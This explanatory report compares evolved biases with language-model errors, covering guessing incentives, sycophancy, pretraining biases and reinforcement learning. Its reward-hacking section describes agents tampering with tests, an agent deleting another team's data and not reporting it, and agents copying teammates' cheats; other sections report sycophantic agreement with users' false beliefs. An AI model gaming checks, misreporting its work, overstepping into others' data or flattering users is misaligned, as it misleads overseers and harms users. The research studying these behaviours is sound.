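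Two animals hear a rustle that has a 2% chance of being a predator. One estimates the chance correctly and runs whenever it exceeds 1%. The other runs only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not, but it puts the chance at 60%. Both run, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour which one has the false belief. They could behave differently in other situations. For example, the second animal may also give up a good feeding ground because it believes that predators live there.

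The assumption is plausible, since a quick and rough alarm may be all that a small brain can manage in the time available. But researchers need to show separately for each bias that such a limit exists. Fox (2024) extends the theory by proposing that people evolved an ability to adjust their own biases, and that the direction of a bias depends on experience and what they learn from others. For example, someone who has lost money to a dishonest seller might come to doubt sellers in general.

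### How overconfidence can spread

The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in 2011 in which overconfidence helps individuals compete. Two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that individual takes it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins. Each individual misjudges the other's strength somewhat and claims the resource whenever it believes itself stronger. An overconfident individual also overestimates its own strength by a fixed amount.

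The average gain from making a claim is

*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × (*w* × *r* − *F*)

where *q* is the chance that the rival backs down, *r* is the value of the resource, *w* is the chance of winning a fight and *F* is the cost of fighting. Suppose the resource is worth 2, a fight costs 1, and the rival backs down half the time. Someone who would win only 30% of fights gains 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 2 − 1) = 0.8 on average by claiming. An individual who correctly judges that the rival is stronger backs down and gets nothing.

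The advantage depends on the resource's value and on how rivals behave. If the resource is worth only 0.5, an individual making the same claim loses about 0.18 on average. If rivals never back down, an individual claiming the more valuable resource loses 0.4. Johnson and Fowler found that populations tend to become overconfident when the resource is valuable enough compared with the cost of a fight. Uncertainty about rivals' strength is essential, because a weaker individual gains nothing by claiming a resource from an opponent who can always see who is stronger.

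McKay and Efferson's distinction also applies here. The model fixes the rule for making a claim, so individuals can become bolder only through false beliefs. Someone with accurate beliefs and a bolder rule could do equally well. The model therefore shows that overconfidence could have evolved this way, but not that human overconfidence did.

### The same threshold for a guess

Suppose a test gives a language model 1 point for a right answer, takes off *t* points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "I don't know". If the model has a probability *c* of being right, an answer earns *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t* on average. Answering pays when

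*c* > *t* / (1 + *t*)

This is the same threshold as the animal's, but with different losses. A wrong answer is a false alarm, with a loss of *t*, and saying "I don't know" when the answer would have been right is a miss, with a loss of 1.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*t*) | Answering pays when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers aren't penalised and "I don't know" earns nothing, any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts.

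Reinforcement learning can quickly teach a model to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose that a model attempts a question eight times, says "I don't know" seven times and makes one lucky guess. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", the GRPO algorithm gives the guess a score of about +2.6 and each admission about −0.4, so the model learns to guess more often.

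In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. They trace the first errors to pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear often enough in its training text. According to their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model will probably get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this mostly doesn't happen because developers want high scores on tests that penalise that answer.

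In 2025, OpenAI used two of its own models to show how counting only right answers can favour guessing. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini first. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

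*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight prominent tests of language models, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, that mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. These tests can affect a model even if its developers don't train on them, because the developers can keep whichever version scores best. Rewards based on a known answer often use the same marking rule.

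Kalai and colleagues therefore want the existing tests to penalise wrong answers. They think that adding separate tests for hallucination would do little while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. They also propose stating the penalty in each question, to indicate how confident the model should be before answering. This would make the tests fairer, but it would not settle what a model should do when a user states no penalty.

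### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test that does penalise wrong answers. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions on business, law, health, science and other subjects. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *t* is 1 and answering pays above 50% confidence. The company also reports a hallucination rate:

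wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports the rate as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

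The rate measures how a model handles the questions it fails to answer correctly, and it can be very different from how often the model is wrong. The published scores let us compare four models. The figures marked "about" come from simple arithmetic on the other scores.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
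| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Opus 5.5 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon had a higher net score because it gave far fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.2 had the best net score of any model. It gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, but there were few such questions.

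The wide spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train and configure a model, and is not an unavoidable limit of the technology. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, so a model can be cautious without being especially capable. The rate can also change a lot between versions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that it fell 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

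A model can get a low error rate by refusing to answer, so the rate means little without the share of right answers. The rate also treats a date the model confidently misremembered the same as one it made up, although the model failed to act on its own uncertainty only in the second case.

Artificial Analysis has begun to count caution in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Right answers on the factual test make up 10% of the total weight, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Despite the smaller weight on avoiding hallucination, one more answer from a model with Opus 5.5's results raises the total only if it has more than about an 83% chance of being right, because the index measures wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't get right, which are few. But the other 85% of the index comes from other tests, where a developer can gain much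 more.

### Who bears the cost of the error

An animal that mistakes a stick for a snake and runs away loses a meal, but the same animal could die if it ignored a real snake. Both outcomes affect that animal's fitness, so both influence selection. A false alarm therefore often benefits the animal that makes it, although the tendency to make false alarms can harm the animal if its surroundings have changed, or make it miserable while keeping it alive.

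The developer's scoring determines how confident a language model must be before it answers, but the user suffers if the answer is wrong. Suppose a wrong drug dose would harm a patient 99 times as much as a right one would help. The user should then want an answer only when the model is more than 99% confident. A model that has learned to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident will suggest many doses that the user would have been better off without.

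Other users may want more guesses. Somebody trying to remember a film's title can check a suggestion in seconds, so a wrong one does almost no harm. No single penalty for wrong answers suits both cases, but a model could serve both users by answering and saying how sure it is.

Models don't reliably signal when they might be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed no doubt in 75.3% of their wrong answers. They were wrong in 64.0% of the answers where they expressed doubt and 40.2% of the answers where they didn't, so a user who trusted every confident-sounding answer would often be misled. When models answered questions that left out information they needed, such as which person or place the user meant, they mentioned the gap or stated what they were assuming only 5.7% of the time.

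### Training that scores stated confidence

Developers can make overconfidence expensive by asking the model for a probability along with its answer. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT trained models with the reward

correctness − (*s* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0 and *s* is the stated probability of being right. The squared part is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. If an answer has a true probability *c* of being right, the average reward is

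*c*² − (*s* − *c*)²

The second term is smallest when the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right. The first term rises with that chance, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 60%, and 0.27 if it is 90%.

Without the separate point for correctness, the model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with an honest stated confidence of 60% would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

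Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions that required combining several facts. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate was 0.37 after ordinary training on right answers and 0.03 after training with the new reward, while the share of right answers was almost the same. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar kinds of question, though a substantial gap remained.

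Small errors in confidence will probably survive even this reward. If the correct confidence is 60%, saying 65% lowers the average reward by only 0.05² = 0.0025, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for saying 90%. The method also needs questions whose answers a program can check, and users benefit only if the product shows them the stated confidence.

### Agreement that pleases the rater

Human ratings can reward a model for endorsing a user's mistake. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees. A rater who notices the error takes off 1 point, while a rater who doesn't notice adds 0.2 because the reply is pleasant. Agreement then raises the average rating whenever raters notice less than 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, of such errors. Sycophancy should therefore be hardest to remove on subjects that raters find difficult to check.

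In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used common misconceptions to test the model that scored replies during Claude 2's training. The model preferred a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception to a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction included a good explanation, the model still preferred the false reply almost half the time for the most difficult misconceptions. People also sometimes chose the sycophantic reply. Those models are old, but the incentive to be sycophantic remains wherever raters reward answers they can't check.

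In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

A sycophantic model may agree with a user's mistake even when it has the right answer, just as a cautious animal may flee without believing that a predator is near. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model's reasoning is also biased. If the model is withholding the right answer, a better reward could bring it out. But if training has taught the model to treat the user's opinion as strong evidence, its reasoning needs correcting too.

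### Cheating that passes the check

An agent can also earn an undeserved reward on a programming task by altering the test that its code has to pass, or by writing code that works only for the cases in the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US government's standards institute, attributes it to reinforcement learning settling on unintended solutions that score highly.

Suppose that honest attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time and that the checker catches 20% of cheats. Cheating then passes 80% of the time. To make cheating earn less reward on average than honest attempts, the developers would have to penalize each caught cheat by more than 2.5 times the reward for a pass, or catch more than 70% of cheats. On an easy task that honest attempts pass 90% of the time, cheating earns less even without a penalty. This kind of training therefore encourages cheating most on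 the tasks a model finds difficult.

An agent that cheats may have reasoned well, but it has a reasoning flaw if it treats a passed check as proof that the job is done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of data that another team was using, which freed the space but defeated the purpose of the task, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

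That case comes from tests by the security company Gray Swan, which put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each version five times. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these results as of December 2026, and Faisal reports the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

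| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them directly. The results suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating on ordinary tasks, although 25 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

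An agent's behaviour also depends on what work it believes will be accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These experiments used models that had already been trained, so they show how readily agents cheat when a check is weak, but not how much training contributed to that.

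Reducing one error that reward favours does not reduce the others. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in fewer than 1% of Gray Swan's runs, yet when it failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining 59% of the time. An agent that never tampers with a test can still gain from guessing if the test gives no credit for "I don't know".

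## Biases learned from human text and how far later training reaches them

A model can pick up errors before any training with rewards. In pretraining, it lowers its loss by predicting what people write, and people often write things that are wrong.

### Why predicting people means predicting their mistakes

Suppose that a question about a medical test comes up often in the training text, and that 30% of the written answers ignore how rare the disease is. If the model gives that wrong answer a probability of *q*, and the right answer the rest, its average loss is

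−0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.3. A model that gave the error a probability of 1% would answer the question better, but its loss would be 1.39, more than twice as high. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to make the mistake as often as people do. On average, the model does better in training with this flaw than without it, as it does with the flaw in the last row of the table in the first section.

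The model can lower its loss further by inferring who is writing. Suppose half the answers come from textbooks, where 5% contain the error, and half from online forums, where 55% do. A model that distinguishes the two can reduce its average loss to 0.44. To do so, it has to learn both the sound method and the unsound one, and when people use each. A pretrained model that neglects base rates may therefore still be able to use them.

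Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, also suggest that models acquire mental shortcuts from human writing, though they did not test where the biases came from. They used a simple classifier to detect, from the internal activity of two open models with about 70 billion weights each, whether a prompt had encouraged or discouraged a shortcut. The classifier was 97.8% accurate on average. Shifting the activity in the direction the classifier had found cut biased answers by 26–32%. This fits the idea that a model can reason with or without the shortcuts, but the shift also made one model noticeably worse at other tasks.

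### Swapping the fine-tuning data

If a bias comes from pretraining, models with the same pretraining should share it even when developers fine-tune them differently. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this on two open models. Developers normally fine-tune OLMo-7B to follow instructions using Tulu-2, a set of curated conversations, and T5-11B using Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times with different random choices, which produced 12 models.

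They then measured 32 biases by asking each question in two versions, one neutral and one containing something that tends to mislead people. For example, the neutral version of an anchoring question asked how much of a budget to allocate, while the other version first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers on a scale from −1 to 1, and it is positive when the model's answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers do.

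Each model's 32 scores form a profile, and the distance between two profiles shows how differently the models are biased.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Pretraining had more influence than the fine-tuning data, but the effect was modest. Models with different pretraining were about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, compared with 4% for fine-tuning data.

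Some biases also became visible only after fine-tuning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After the usual fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, and most of the models retrained on the other dataset kept the same direction of bias. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning reveals. However, a pretrained model can also score near zero because it barely follows the question.

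OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so the experiment can't show that human writing caused the difference. A comparison of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are more alike, gave the same grouping. All the fine-tuning trained models to imitate written responses, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would have done.

Earlier findings were mixed. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. In 2024, Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction tuning could add biases that the pretrained model had not shown. These findings are compatible if later training mainly changes how strongly a model expresses tendencies it already has.

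### How often models give the biased answer

The largest study, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, for eight biases and collected about 2.8 million responses. The models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8–57.3% of cases.

One framing question offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. The first is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but the second sounds better. On framing questions, Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer about 74% of the time and the larger phi-4 about 18%. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but increased the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character.

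Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers whether or not they were correct, so these percentages are not error rates. Some of the biased answers are reasonable. In another of their examples, one person wears overalls and another wears dress trousers, and the model has to say which is the therapist and which the electrician. Saying that the person in dress trousers is the therapist counts as biased, but clothes are evidence about someone's job. A model that chose at random would also give many "biased" answers, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for judging how badly any of them reasons.

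### Whether thinking longer helps

Psychologists often blame human biases on quick, intuitive judgement, which slower thought can correct. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, so its biases might shrink as it thinks for longer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 12,350 calls to seven models. Stronger models already existed, but the study used these: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3.

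The test used 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases, and measured how far a misleading detail moved the model's answer along a fixed scale. A score of 0.1 on an 11-option scale is a shift of one option.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | stay close to a number they have just seen | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | overrate whatever comes easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
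| Escalation of commitment | put more into a failing plan | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation | favour evidence for what they already think | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | choose differently when gains become losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | weigh a loss more than an equal gain | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Only anchoring went in the human direction, and it did so in all seven models. Four of the other biases went the opposite way in every model. But with just five scenarios per bias, only the framing reversal remained statistically reliable after correction for testing several biases.

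Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have overcorrected them, but the study did not test this. A negative score is also not always a mistake. For example, the loss aversion result is what one would expect from a model that simply picks the option with the highest average payoff.

No model's bias fell reliably as it thought for longer. Across the four families, reasoning models scored an average of 0.031 further from zero than their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference small enough to be chance. Asking a model to repeat every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average.

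The length of the models' thinking varied less than the limits Kraishan set, which went up to 8,192 tokens. Claude averaged at most 620 tokens, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and averaged between 1,300 and 1,600 tokens at all three limits. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that think for tens of thousands of tokens.

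### New reasoning or better odds

More thinking at the time of use doesn't change the weights, but reinforcement learning does. If it can only make a model's existing good reasoning more frequent, it can't remove a flaw that spoils every attempt. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@*k*, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability *q* on each attempt, it is

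1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 54%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the pretrained model would solve about 99% of the problems and the trained one 60%.

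*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in mathematics, programming and problems with images, models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them as attempts increased to the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, longer training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

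Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes sound solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. Because a model given many attempts can guess the right answer, they read the pretrained model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. Unlike reinforcement learning, imitating a stronger model's worked solutions raised the success rate at every number of attempts. But the evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. When Wen and colleagues required sound reasoning throughout, the trained model stayed ahead of the pretrained one on the AIME at every number of attempts.

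Reinforcement learning may need to change only a small share of a model's token choices to improve its reasoning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B, which solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems per attempt before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. They let the original model write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This hybrid solved 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the improvement.

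A superficial change, making the original model begin with "Alright" as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually to check its work. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the success rate fell to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check.

With 256 attempts, the original and trained models each solved about 61%, while the hybrid solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, perhaps because the hybrid kept more of the original model's variety.

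For many human biases, it may be enough to make the model use sound methods it already knows more often. Human text can lead a model to neglect base rates, but it also contains thousands of explanations of how to use them, so the model probably uses them correctly some of the time. Reinforcement learning can then make the correct method the usual one, provided that the tasks reward it. Flaws that human writing seldom corrects are harder to remove, because the model may never produce a good attempt for training to reinforce.

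### Longer training and combined skills

One response to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, which the researchers periodically reset so that the model would keep improving. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But these are pass@1 scores, which measure success on a single attempt, so they can't show whether the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts.

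*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains both when the model gets one attempt at a problem and when it gets 256. The method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability and adds guidance from a teacher before reinforcement learning. The new reasoning patterns therefore come at least partly from the teacher.

A stronger response is that a model can learn to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model several ways to transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks that applied one transformation to the result of another. The model could then solve combinations it had never practised, including longer ones. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. In their account of the work, they argue that pass@*k*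 makes reinforcement learning look weak mainly on tasks the original model can already solve in a reasonable number of attempts.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented the rules of the task, so they could check every step. Their model learned to shorten strings by replacing one group of letters at a time, and then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, making one replacement at a time would exceed that limit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, while the post-trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

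It did so by merging steps. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" straight into "a". Nobody had shown it such shortcuts, and the reward checked only the format and the final letter. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked less well, because the model also learned the invalid replacements that some of those attempts contained. Reinforcement learning made these rarer, since they were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. This is direct evidence that an outcome reward can remove an unsound step when that step often leads to failure.

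The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any of the circuits in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved between 4 and 27 of 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels in 16 attempts. The researchers also checked 9 circuits for a simplification that the training had never required, and the model could apply it on 7 of them.

Other experiments found that knowing the separate skills was not enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations only if earlier fine-tuning had included some short chains. Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers an explanation based on how often the model succeeds by chance. In its experiment, the two skills were moving the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and adding 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum.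 The test required two to four of these operations in a row.

| What the model had practised | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after reinforcement learning | Gemma-3-1B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| one skill only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| both skills, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| both skills and 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% |
| both skills and 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% |

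Both models could perform the skills almost perfectly after practising them separately, but only Gemma then learned to combine them. It could do so because, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave training a few successes to reinforce.

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities depends on what the model can do beforehand. If the model sometimes succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning makes success more likely. If it has the required skills but never combines them, it usually needs some examples first, and if it lacks one of the skills, it needs to learn that skill. This accounts for most of the conflicting results, although Qu's experiments used small models and simple tasks. It also agrees with the theory of Barzilai and colleagues, in which training doesn't reinforce a good step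 unless the model sometimes completes the rest of the solution.

### How far a correction spreads

When training rewards only correct mathematics or working code, ignoring base rates when advising a user never lowers the model's reward. Such training can correct that mistake only as a side effect of correcting something else.

Even when both tasks are checkable, training on one affects the other to varying degrees. Yuan and colleagues found that a model that had learned to combine skills on one task could do so on another without practising combinations there, as long as it already knew that task's basic skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised success on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

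But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills well through reinforcement learning still failed, in almost all cases, on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. A correction seems to spread most easily when the new task uses the same procedure on different material.

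There is less evidence on questions without checkable answers. Two of Kraishan's comparisons are relevant because DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 went through extensive reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Ignoring direction, the average bias was 0.275 for R1 and 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3. It was 0.301 for the thinking version of Qwen3 and 0.287 for the non-thinking version. If training on mathematics and code had greatly reduced these biases, R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 should have scored much lower than their counterparts.

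The comparison is limited because the paired models differ in more than their training on checkable problems, and 30 multiple-choice decisions are a narrow sample of judgement. Knipper and colleagues did find that R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, resisted framing better than other models, but they did not find that the two resisted the other biases to a similar degree. Kraishan points out that a test counting only human-like answers would miss a model that had overcorrected.

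A better experiment would be to train copies of one model with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then compare their everyday judgements with the original's. If the copies were less biased, developers could correct some biases without scoring everyday judgements directly. If not, they would need to reward the judgements themselves, which are usually scored by human raters who may share the biases.

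People's learning also transfers unevenly. Graduate training in psychology improved everyday statistical reasoning but training in chemistry did not, perhaps because psychology students practise on messy evidence about people, which is much closer to everyday judgement. By analogy, a model might gain more from questions with checkable answers set in ordinary situations, such as what a positive test means for a particular patient, than from harder competition mathematics.

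## What designers can add to make training catch a flaw

A developer can act against a flaw before it does harm, while natural selection acts only after some animals have died or had fewer offspring because of it. A developer who suspects that a model neglects base rates can write questions that expose the mistake, add them to training and change the score so that the model loses reward for making it.

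The formula for expected loss of reward, *p* × *d*, shows which of these changes a flaw needs. The flaw that arises in 1 task in 1,000 and loses half the reward there has an expected loss of 0.0005. If developers fill 2% of the training with tasks that trigger it, that loss rises to about 0.01, or 20 times as much. Extra tasks don't help with a flaw that never changes the answer, because *d* is still zero, so developers have to score the reasoning as well. If every attempt at a task fails, even a serious flaw can survive until the model gets credit for partial success.

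### Cases written for a known flaw

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much training can do once people have named a failure and built tests for it. They had AI agents do the research, which covered ten failures in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Some are reasoning flaws or close to them, such as giving in to a user's false belief or answering confidently without knowing. Others are not, such as obeying a disguised harmful request.

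Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the agents' score was

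gap closed = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

and the overall score was the geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 0% of the gap would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore gained nothing from a trick that worked on only some of the tests.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another test the agents never saw. The gains mostly held in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not generalise. Similarly, KataGo learned to resist the ring attacks it had practised against but then lost to new ones.

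Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers covered. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of the value of a fast, reliable score than of who has better ideas.

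Nearly three-quarters of the agents' methods trained the model partly on its own outputs. This suggests that the models could already behave well some of the time, and training works best when they can. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

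Nobody has tested whether these gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also need a test for the flaw, so they cannot help with one that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to use the failures of earlier models to forecast those of the next generation.

### Scores for single steps

Harder tasks often give training no successful attempts to reinforce. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a model with 7 billion weights failed every attempt at 79% of the problems in one difficult mathematics set. After a full round of reinforcement learning, it still failed every attempt at 78% of them.

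A process reward model, a second model that scores each step, can supply the missing signal, but some of its scores are wrong. When training optimised the step scores directly, the model being trained learned to write steps that scored higher, but its share of right answers stayed flat.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore let the answer checker decide whenever it can. If some attempts pass and others fail, only the checker's results count. If all of them fail, the step scores take over, and each step gets credit for itself and everything after it:

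*c*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₛ

Here *r*ⱼ is the score of step *j*, and *s* is the last step. Suppose the steps of one attempt score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and those of another score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The first step gets 1.8 in one attempt and 1.2 in the other, so training favours the opening that led to higher-scoring steps. Longer solutions get larger sums when the scores are all positive, which could encourage padding. Even so, average accuracy on six sets of problems rose by about 12% for this model and 20% for a smaller one.

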